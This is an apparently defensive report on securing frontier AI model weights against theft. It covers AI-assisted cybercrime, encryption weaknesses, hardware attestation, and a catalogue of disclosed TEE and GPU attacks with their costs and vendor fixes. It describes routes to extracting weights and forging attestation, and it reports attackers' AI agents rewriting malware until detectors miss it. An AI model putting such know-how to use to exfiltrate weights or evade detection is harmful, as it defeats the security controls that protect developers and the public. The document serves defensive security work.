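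In the ShinyHunters cases, which are relevant to claims about organised cybercrime, one operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Affiliates who broke into a technology provider took more than a terabyte of data. A two-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size would take up half a terabyte. These groups usually look for customer data, so the cases don't show that they want model weights, but at least one of them can get that much data out of a company.

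Better attackers can also make a working control less useful. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. A developer's detection system could therefore recognise every known sample in an auditor's test and still miss a version written afterwards.

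Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in these operations, and it is hard to know how much they could have done without AI. But other organisations expect attackers to keep improving quickly. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 intelligence agencies warned leaders about AI-powered attacks, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a similar warning in August from more than 100 companies. Some of these companies sell AI models or security services, so they know the subject but also have a commercial interest in it.

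A developer could write its claim to cover "organised cybercrime as of 1 January 2027". Criminals could then improve without making the claim false, but the claim would become less useful in a safety case, because the criminals who might steal the weights would be stronger than the ones it describes. If the developer leaves out the date, the claim stays relevant, but someone has to keep checking what criminals can do.

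Defining attackers by their budget doesn't solve the problem either. If AI halves the cost of an attempt, the same money buys twice as many. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, going from twenty attempts to forty raises the chance of at least one success from 64 to 87 percent.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Developers can use the same AI tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests that defenders are benefiting on a large scale.

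The companies behind the August letter wrote that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had "accumulated for years" and that a "defenders' window" was open, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), makes a related argument about encryption. He argues that this is a good time to learn which of the new public-key algorithms AI can break, because the world is already replacing its older ones.

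Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, disagrees about the present balance between attackers and defenders. He acknowledges some progress in using AI to secure software, but thinks the situation "favors attackers" and may do so for some time.

One reason to agree with him is that a defender has to fix nearly every flaw. Suppose a developer's systems contain 100 exploitable flaws and it fixes 90 of them. If attackers have an independent 10 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, they will find at least one about 65 percent of the time. Fixing nine more would lower that chance to 10 percent, a larger reduction than the first 90 repairs achieved.

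Defenders also have to check what their tools report. Green's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) compares two attacks that Mythos Preview found. One broke HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and anyone could test the attack on a weakened version of the scheme in a few hours. The other, a faster attack on a reduced form of the encryption method AES, was much harder to verify. A proof that a computer can check would help, but human experts would still need to confirm that it proves the right statement. A developer with thousands of reported flaws has to decide which are real while attackers may already be trying some of them.

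The calculation above is probably too pessimistic for a frontier developer defending its own code against criminals. If both sides use similar models, the criminals are likely to miss the same flaws that the developer misses. The developer may also have a better model. In the cyberattacks Anthropic described, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

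This advantage is smaller for a supplier's software or hardware, which the developer may be unable to inspect or change. It also disappears if someone steals the better model. Even if defenders eventually gain more than attackers, attackers could be ahead for long enough early on to steal weights that nobody can recover.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use. It called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies wrote that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography.

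Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the encryption's underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Any security claim that depended on the affected encryption therefore had an unknown fault from the day the developer made it.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. According to the article, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. For several months, other developers could have cited this encryption as evidence without knowing that anyone doubted it. They now know that a weakness exists but not exactly where, so they still can't test their own systems for it.

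### Which encryption is affected?

The two main forms of encryption are symmetric and public-key. Symmetric encryption, such as AES, uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can observe. It also produces digital signatures, which show who sent a message or made a piece of software.

Neither the NSA nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. The public evidence is as follows:

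- The joint statement rules out NIST's post-quantum standards. Post-quantum cryptography is public-key cryptography meant to resist quantum computers.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, assumes that someone has made a substantial advance with ordinary computers against at least one widely used public-key system. It was not told the details, as the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) notes.
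- Several cryptographers suspect P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.
- Google and Mozilla both announced after the warning that they were moving away from P-256. Neither company confirmed that it was the algorithm in question, and Mozilla said it had no inside information.

P-256 is therefore only a reasonable guess. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told Reuters that nothing in the browser makers' announcements indicated they believed anyone had a practical way to break it.

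According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said that the NSA's warning referred to a different discovery, not to the four papers on lattices that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards.

### What this means for encrypted weights

Weights stored under AES-256 are probably not directly affected. The NSA's list of recommended algorithms still includes AES-256, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*, and Anthropic's faster attack on a reduced form of AES did not affect any system in use. But a developer may use public-key cryptography to protect the AES key or send it to another site. An attacker who could break that protection would get the key and could then decrypt the weights without breaking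 AES.

Weights in transit are more exposed. When a developer sends a model to a new data centre, the two sides often use public-key cryptography to agree on the key for the connection. An attacker could record the transfer now and decrypt it years later, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. If the developer adopts new encryption in 2027, that will not protect a transfer recorded in 2026.

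Such a recording also makes the claim's period ambiguous. If someone records the encrypted weights in 2026 and decrypts them in 2029, a developer could argue that no theft happened in 2026. For a safety case, the claim should cover anything an attacker records during the period, however long it takes them to read it. The developer would then need a list of past transfers and the method that protected each one. With that list, the developer can work out which models might be exposed and how dangerous they would still be, though it can't make the old transfers safe.

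Digital signatures create a different risk. An attacker who could forge them might impersonate one of the developer's servers or install altered firmware (the basic software built into a device) on machines that process weights. The NSA warned that the algorithms for checking firmware "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Some developers may therefore have to replace working hardware.

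For now, these risks matter most to claims of security against states. Mozilla described a possible "immediate but narrow threat" from well-resourced states to valuable targets, and frontier weights are such a target. A claim limited to organised cybercrime has lost less support, since criminals would first need the unpublished method and perhaps a great deal of computing power. That may change, because the government agencies expect AI capabilities of this kind to spread to criminals, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Someone who stole one of the unreleased models could also use it to search for the same weaknesses.

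A developer can start by listing where it relies on public-key cryptography, a step the NSA recommends, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. It should then replace that cryptography first on the connections that carry weights. Google recommends a hybrid method that combines an older algorithm with a post-quantum one, so that an eavesdropper has to break both.

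The hybrid is useful because the replacements may have weaknesses of their own. Anthropic's lattice papers describe an attack that would need a quantum computer and beats existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that it still considers the new standards among the strongest available, but that the results lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind them. Anthropic and a group of outside cryptographers both recommend systems that can switch algorithms quickly. A developer that finishes its migration in 2027 may have to redo part of it.

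## How hardware attestation protects weights in use

Even unbreakable encryption protects weights only while they are stored or in transit. A processor needs the unencrypted weights to run a model, so the server decrypts them into its memory. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can then copy the weights from memory. If the developer rents the server, these people usually work for the cloud provider.

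A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never have (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). An administrator who copies this memory gets only encrypted data. Two prominent versions, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine.

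A developer needs a way to verify that isolation is switched on, because a dishonest operator could start model M in an ordinary virtual machine and say it was a confidential one. Remote attestation lets the developer check this through a signed hardware report before handing over the decryption key.

### Protection on the GPU

Most of a model's arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), so the weights have to leave the server's main processor (CPU). The CPU's protection doesn't cover the weights on the GPU, so the GPU needs its own.

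NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer this on a large scale. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct NVLink connections between GPUs. A developer that splits a model across several H100s has to send the traffic between them through the host to protect it. The same paper reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, but the researchers could not test it because no cloud provider yet offered it in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also describes encrypted NVLink connections, and says that weights are "protected" in GPU memory.

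An inventory entry that says "confidential GPU" could refer to either generation. The difference matters little if the attacker is a remote administrator, but more if the attacker can open the server and attach equipment to it.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose the developer sends model M to a partner's data centre, where it will run on Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. In June 2026, NVIDIA updated a blueprint for running proprietary models on machines that another organisation owns. The process works roughly as follows:

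1. The developer encrypts M, sends it to the data centre and keeps the key.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU calculates a hash of the software it loads.
3. The virtual machine asks the CPU for a report that contains this hash. A protected program on the same server checks the report and signs it with a key that traces back to Intel. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* calls the result a quote.
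4. The GPU starts in confidential mode, sets up an encrypted channel with the virtual machine, and produces its own signed report on its firmware and driver (the software that operates it).
5. Verifiers check both reports. In the arrangement that Intel documents, an Intel service checks the CPU, and an NVIDIA service compares the GPU's report with known good values. Each report can include a random number chosen for that check, which shows that it isn't a recording of an old one.
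6. A key service compares the results with the developer's policy and, if they satisfy it, releases the key into the virtual machine's protected memory.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The process for AMD processors is similar. AMD describes five steps, and in the last one the owner of the virtual machine trusts the machine with secrets. One sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* combines two AMD processors with eight NVIDIA GPUs.

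If the operator adds a program that copies weights to a disk, the software's hash changes and the key service does not release the key. The key service still releases the key if the developer's approved software has a bug that lets customers download files, because the hash is correct.

The policy controls only the release of the key. Once the virtual machine has the weights, refusing its next request for the key does not remove them. Somebody has to stop the machine, and the developer may need the operator's help to do that.

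### What the developer still has to trust

NVIDIA describes theft by the owner of the infrastructure as the biggest risk for companies that deploy models on other people's machines, and presents attestation as a way to take the host's software out of the list of things they have to trust. The list that remains is still fairly long:

| What the developer trusts | What it contributes | What could go wrong |
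|---|---|---|
| The chip makers | They design the isolation and certify each chip | A design flaw exposes the weights while every report looks normal |
| The signing keys | They show that a report came from a genuine chip | Someone who extracts a key forges reports for an ordinary machine |
| The firmware | It carries out part of the isolation | A bug lets the host read protected memory |
| The verifier and its reference data | They determine which reports pass | Old data lets a machine with a known flaw pass |
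| The key-release policy | It sets the conditions for releasing the key | A loose policy releases the key to the wrong software |
| Whoever has physical custody | They keep attackers away from the hardware | A bribed technician attacks the chips directly |

The first four rows can all depend on the same company. Intel makes the chip, certifies its keys, writes the firmware and offers to verify the result. Anyone can check an Intel quote, so a developer can reduce this dependence by running its own verifier, but it still needs Intel's reference data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a similar option for GPUs, a verifier that keeps local copies of NVIDIA's data and so can work at a site without an internet connection.

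When a cloud partner runs the machines, the need to trust its physical custody of them is the hardest to remove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that cloud providers must still be trusted to protect the hardware against physical attack. Attestation can stop a partner's administrators from simply reading the weights, but the partner still controls the building and the hardware in it. Attestation therefore only partly resolves the question, raised in the dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners, of whether a developer trusts its hosts or defends against them.

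Several attacks on TEEs have used this kind of access. *AI Security Priorities* argues that TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, and proposes a "secure weight module" instead. This device would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software. It is only a proposal, so a developer that needs protection today has to combine a TEE with guards, locks and checks on staff.

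### How a repair shows up in attestation

A TEE's trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the TEE to keep its guarantee. When a vendor fixes a flaw in an updatable part of the TCB, it can raise that part's security version number. The chip can then refuse to load an older, vulnerable version. Some parts, such as the CPU's logic, can't be updated, and a flaw there may need a workaround or a new chip.

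The repair also has to reach the verifiers, or they will keep accepting unrepaired machines. Each vendor handles this differently:

- Intel runs a "TCB recovery", in which it publishes new reference data and new certificates. Verifiers that use the data can tell which machines are out of date. If the repair affects firmware other than the TDX module (the software that manages confidential virtual machines), the operator has to register the machine with Intel again.
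- AMD builds the version numbers into the signing key. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the chip derives the key from its own secret and four version numbers, so new firmware produces a new key, for which AMD issues a matching certificate.
- NVIDIA publishes a signed list of correct measurements for each version of its driver and GPU firmware, as documentation hosted by the IETF, an internet standards body, shows.

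Vendors also need a way to revoke a certificate, for example when someone has extracted a signing key. AMD publishes a revocation list, and its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the format. The results described in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate and why. A verifier that ignores the revocation status could accept a forged report.

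Intel suggests a policy for Intel machines in which the verifier checks the machine's status, then the age of its TCB, and then which published security advisories apply to it. A developer could accept a machine that is two weeks out of date but reject it if one of the advisories describes a way to read protected memory.

The repair itself can take from minutes to months. Operators can install some TDX module updates while the machine is running, if their hypervisor supports this. Otherwise they have to restart it. Other repairs need a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, and operators have to wait for the server's manufacturer to supply one.

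Attestation can also lag behind the repair. For one flaw in its Xeon 6 processors, Intel released corrected microcode (low-level instructions inside the CPU) while its TCB recovery was still "planned". Until a TCB recovery takes place, Intel's status data don't distinguish operators who have installed the repair from those who haven't.

The vendor's data can also be wrong. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, by Scott_R_Intel, told customers that in May 2025 Intel's data listed a BIOS update as required for some machines that needed only a simpler update. A developer with a strict policy could have cut off machines that were already safe. A separate fault left some advisories off the list that Intel's verification software returned, which weakened the third check. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* reports that a release in late 2025 fixed this, and that the fault never affected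 the "up to date" status.

### The grace period

If Intel enforced each TCB recovery immediately, every machine without the repair would fail attestation on the same day. Intel warns that this could deny service to a large percentage of users. It therefore offers the new reference data immediately to verifiers that request "early" data, but makes it the default only after 12 months.

| TCB recovery | Available as "early" data | Default |
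|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Two verifiers can therefore give opposite results for the same machine on the same day. Suppose a server has a fourth-generation Xeon processor and version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, which met the requirement for recovery 20. On 1 January 2027, a verifier that uses Intel's default data would report the module as up to date. A verifier that uses early data would report it as out of date, because recovery 21 had required version 1.5.24 almost 11 months earlier. Both results follow Intel's rules, so a developer that cites attestation as evidence should specify which data the verifier used.

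Intel also lets verifiers choose a level between the two. In the 12 months before a recovery becomes the default, Intel may publish more, and an operator may have installed the first repair but not the second. In such cases, a verifier can request the data for a particular recovery, as Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

Storing the data locally creates a shorter grace period. Verifiers in production have to use stored copies of Intel's data, which currently expire 30 days after download. An older Intel article describes how an operator can download a copy the day before a recovery and use it while updating its machines. The developer should therefore find out who controls the copy, because a partner that controls it can give itself up to 30 extra days.

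How long should the developer wait? Suppose that after Intel publishes a flaw, criminals need 30 days on average to build a working attack, and that the attack is equally likely to appear on any given day until it does. The chance that it exists before a grace period of *G* days ends is

1 − e^(−*G*/30)

This is about 21 percent for one week, 63 percent for 30 days and almost 100 percent for a year. Even with an attack, the criminals may need administrator rights or access to the building before they can use it. But a developer that accepts Intel's default should assume that an attack will exist before its verifier starts rejecting vulnerable machines.

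Cutting off machines also reduces computing capacity. Suppose M runs on 1,000 servers, and the partner can repair 600 within a week but needs two months for the other 400. If the developer allows only one week, it loses 40 percent of its capacity for about seven weeks. If it allows two months, up to 400 servers run M with a published flaw. It could instead keep M on the 600 repaired servers and run less dangerous models on the rest. The developer has to decide before a flaw appears, because a company that is already short of computing power will find reasons to delay cutting machines off.

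Older processors eventually lose the grace period permanently. Intel stops assessing a processor for new flaws at the end of its servicing lifetime. According to Intel, a machine with that processor no longer gets a positive result after the next TCB recovery. A developer that uses older hardware for backups or research should know these dates in advance.

### What a fresh report proves about model M

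Suppose that, to support its claim that M's weights are safe from organised cybercrime, the developer gets a valid report on 1 June from one server in its partner's data centre, checked against early data. If the signing keys are safe, the report is strong evidence of three things:

- The CPU and GPU are genuine and running in confidential mode.
- The virtual machine started with the software that the developer approved.
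- The firmware is at least as new as the developer's policy requires.

These facts are useful because a criminal who takes over the partner's hypervisor can't simply read the weights, and the partner can't quietly roll back the firmware.

The report can't show that the firmware has no unknown flaws. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed flaws in versions 1.5.28 and earlier of the TDX module for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors. The affected versions include 1.5.24, which Intel had asked for in February. A server that installed 1.5.24 promptly would have passed the strictest check on 1 June despite having a flaw that Intel rated high severity.

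In a five-month review of two features of the TDX module in 2025, engineers from Google and Intel also found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. Intel has since fixed all five vulnerabilities. The review gives reason to trust the module more than before, but also to expect flaws in the features it did not examine.

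A valid report also does not show that the people involved are honest. One of the developer's engineers who can edit the key-release policy could approve a version of the software that sends the weights elsewhere. The server would then pass attestation, because its software matches the policy. Changes to the policy and to the list of approved software therefore need a second person's approval, just as direct access to the weights does.

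The attestation report also doesn't cover physical security. It identifies a chip but not its location, so a server moved to a criminal group's workshop could still produce a valid report. The developer can make this harder by recording each chip's identity at installation and releasing keys only to chips on that list. It would then need a person on site, or some other evidence, to confirm that the servers are still where they were installed.

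## Disclosed flaws in GPUs and confidential computing

Since December 2024, researchers have published at least ten attacks on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel and AMD processors, and others have attacked the memory of NVIDIA's GPUs. Several of these attacks could have let someone copy model weights from a server that had passed attestation the same day.

Confidential computing, the use of TEEs to protect data while a processor works on it, depends on three guarantees. Secrecy means the host can't read protected memory. Integrity means the host can't change that memory without detection. Attestation means the signed report accurately describes the machine and its software. A claim about weight theft depends on all three, because an attacker who breaks integrity or attestation can often get the weights too.

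### Attacks that expose the weights

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD's processors use a table in memory to record who owns each page and who may access it. Fabricked stops the processor from setting up this table properly, but the processor still reports success. The host can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access, but it does require control of the firmware that starts the server, which a cloud provider has.

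An attacker who can read this memory may need to copy only the key that decrypts the weights, rather than terabytes of data. The virtual machine receives this key, which is 32 bytes long for AES-256, and the encrypted file is usually on the partner's own disks. Unless the software has already erased the key, the attacker can copy it and decrypt the file elsewhere.

In September, *Mior* (2026) described a second software-only attack that leaves critical SEV-SNP protections uninitialised and lets a malicious host read and change protected memory. The attack comes from XCA, a research project that also lists Fabricked among its attacks, but it interferes with the processor's setup in a different way. A developer that had checked for the Fabricked repair would therefore have had to check again.

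In *DDRop*, also from September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exposed memory on Intel's TDX by inserting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. The board makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. TDX and SEV-SNP don't guarantee freshness, meaning they can't confirm that encrypted data is the latest version. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published a month earlier, had listed hardware detection of replayed memory among the properties of a TEE.

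On TDX, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original data. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers showed this only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode prevents tampering between virtual machines that use different keys.

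In January 2026, researchers disclosed StackWarp, an attack on the integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed in *StackWarp* that a malicious host can change a virtual machine's stack pointer, which programs use to keep track of their data and of what to run next. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone with administrator control of the host could use this to run malicious code inside the virtual machine. That code could read whatever the virtual machine can read, which may include the weights.

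The official severity ratings don't reflect this risk well. In *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, AMD scored StackWarp at 3.2 out of 10, or 4.6 on a newer version of the scale, and recorded no loss of confidentiality. AMD scored Fabricked at 5.9 and again recorded no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers showed that a host could decrypt protected memory. A developer that reviewed only advisories with high scores, or only those that recorded a loss of confidentiality, would have missed both.

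Vendors also disclosed flaws that had no well-known name or public demonstration. In February, Intel (2026) fixed several in the TDX module, rated them high severity, and warned that they could disclose information. In the same month, AMD (2026) listed a flaw, scored 8.7, in a debugging interface. The lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that attackers could not use such flaws.

Some attacks reveal information without reading the protected memory directly. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes research in which a malicious host infers data by observing how a confidential virtual machine uses shared parts of the processor. Intel leaves the defence to the software inside the TEE. The attack probably threatens customers' prompts more than the weights, because the leak depends on memory accesses that vary with the secret, and software usually reads weights in an order that doesn't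 depend on their values.

### Attacks that forge attestation

An attacker who can forge attestation can set up another machine, make it look trustworthy, and get the developer's key service to send it the key. The attacker doesn't have to read the memory of the server that runs model M.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on SGX. SGX is an Intel TEE that protects individual programs, including the one that signs reports for TDX. The researchers extracted SGX's secret attestation key with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

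WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Later that month, the researchers published TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. They extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys "from fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel.

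Attackers can use an extracted signing key on any machine. Suppose the developer releases the decryption key for M's weights to any genuine, up-to-date Intel server that reports the right software. A criminal group could buy such a server, extract its signing key, and use it to sign a false report for an ordinary computer. The group would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, but it wouldn't need physical access to the developer's data centre. If the developer releases keys only to chips it has listed, the group would need a signing key from one of those chips.

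AMD's attestation has failed in other ways. BadRAM, an attack disclosed in December 2024, makes a memory module appear larger than it is, so that two addresses lead to the same data. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers used less than $10 of equipment to undermine SEV-SNP's protections, including attestation. Intel was much less affected. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, an attacker could learn the pattern of writes to SGX or TDX memory but could not read the data.

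*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors. Someone with this secret should be able to calculate the chip's signing key for any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaw. A firmware update can prevent future extractions, but it can't restore trust in a chip whose secret has already leaked. The developer would have to remove that chip from its list of trusted chips.

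DDRop can forge a TDX report without extracting a key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software, then overwrites the record of which software it started with. The TDX module signs a valid report that contains the false record. This works even in the stronger mode that stops the attacker from reading other customers' memory, so switching to that mode wouldn't be enough to protect weights that the developer releases based on a report.

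### Why a CPU flaw also affects the GPU

A GPU can produce a genuine report, run in confidential mode and encrypt its traffic, and still receive M's weights from a thief's virtual machine. The GPU's report describes only the GPU, so the developer relies on the CPU's report to learn which software controls the other end of the encrypted channel.

If an attacker forges the CPU's report, the encryption between CPU and GPU still protects the weights from others, but not from the attacker, who controls the virtual machine that holds the keys. The weights also pass through that machine in readable form before they reach the GPU, so the attacker can copy them there.

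TEE.fail used extracted CPU attestation keys to run AI workloads without TEE protection while passing attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing. The attack did not require breaking the GPU's own encryption, so repairing the GPU alone would not solve the problem. Nor would a newer GPU, because even a Blackwell GPU depends on a trustworthy virtual machine at the other end.

If someone extracts an attestation key from an Intel CPU, the developer using that CPU should also reconsider what it knows about every NVIDIA GPU attached to the same machine, even if NVIDIA has published no advisory. A developer that records its CPUs and GPUs separately could miss this connection.

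### Attacks from another customer's program

Some attackers need neither administrator rights nor physical access. They can rent time on the same GPU or run an ordinary program on the same server.

Rowhammer attacks exploit a physical weakness in memory chips. A program that repeatedly accesses some rows of memory can flip bits (change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse) in nearby rows it has no permission to change. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (April 2026) describes an attack that combines such flips with weaknesses in GPU drivers to gain full control of the system. The attack worked even with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of memory a device can access. In one demonstration, the attackers extracted the weights of a large language model.

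Error-correcting code (ECC) memory can detect and repair single flipped bits but is less reliable when several flip together. In August, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, the first Rowhammer attack to defeat ECC on NVIDIA GPUs. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, on four workstation cards, an ordinary program gained full control of the system with ECC switched on. The researchers scheduled their attack code for release on 15 November.

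This attack may pose only a limited threat to frontier weights. Root's *GPUThor* (2026), written for the security company Kaspersky, calls it only partially effective and describes such attacks as largely theoretical. A developer that investigates unexplained resets could also notice it. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that, with ECC on, the attack forced one card to reset about every two hours and to flag itself for replacement within a day.

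Frontier models also usually run on data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory. The Toronto group's first GPU attack, GPUHammer, produced no flips on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Research Reveals GPUHammer's Capability To Destroy AI Model Accuracy*. But GPUThor produces up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, according to CyberInsider (2026), so GPUHammer's failure on the H100 is poor evidence that a much stronger attack would fail. A developer should also consider any compressed copy that a researcher has put on a workstation.

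Flaws in ordinary software can let a program escape too. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives GPU access to containers, which are packaged programs that share one operating system. NVIDIA fixed two flaws in the toolkit that could let a malicious container take control of the host, one in September 2024 (CVE-2024-0132 in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws) and one in July 2025 (CVE-2025-23266). On a shared server without a working TEE, such a container could reach another customer's model.

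A developer that meets RAND's SL3 benchmark doesn't share the machines that hold its model weights with other organisations, which removes the easiest way to carry out these attacks. Its own staff and AI agents may still run programs on those machines. An employee without permission to read M's weights could run one of these attacks from an ordinary account, so the developer must include such employees when it counts the people who could reach the weights.

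### Corruption without theft

*GPUHammer* (2025) describes an attack that damages models without copying them, and reports eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000. One flip could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, according to SecurityWeek. NVIDIA confirmed the findings and told customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which can slow AI workloads by up to 10 percent and use up to 6.25 percent of the card's memory.

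This attack doesn't invalidate a claim about theft, because the attacker gets no copy of the weights. It would affect other parts of a safety case, because the developer tested the original weights and customers would now be using altered ones. The developer can check for the damage by comparing the hash of the weights in memory with that of the original file, or by asking the model a fixed set of test questions.

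In July 2025, an assessor could reasonably have recorded GPU Rowhammer as a threat to model accuracy and left it out of a review of weight theft. By April 2026, GPUBreach had shown that an attacker could use the same physical weakness to extract weights, which made that assessment out of date.

### What the vendors repair

Vendors have mostly fixed flaws that can be exploited with software alone, but have mostly declined to fix those that require an interposer. The table lists the main cases where the vendor's response is public.

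| Attack | Main products affected | What the attacker needs | Equipment | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 | Physical access, or in some cases control of host software or BIOS updates | Under $10 | Firmware update |
| GPUHammer, July 2025 | NVIDIA A6000 | A program on the GPU | None | Switch on ECC |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access and control of the host | Under €50 | Outside the threat model |
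| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Administrator control of the host | None | Microcode or firmware update |
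| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Control of the host and its boot firmware | None | Firmware update |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | Four NVIDIA workstation cards | A program on the GPU | None | Updated guidance |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the host | $159 in parts | Outside the threat model |

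A threat model lists the attackers and methods that a product should resist. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no fix for the Battering RAM attack because it was outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. Intel took the same position on the TEE.fail attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies repeated it for DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

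A developer benefits from a repair only if it can verify that the repair was applied. AMD released a microcode fix for StackWarp in July 2025 and published a bulletin on the flaw on 15 January 2026, but added the version numbers that verifiers should look for only on 27 February. For those six weeks, a developer could not tell from the bulletin which attestation reports came from repaired machines.

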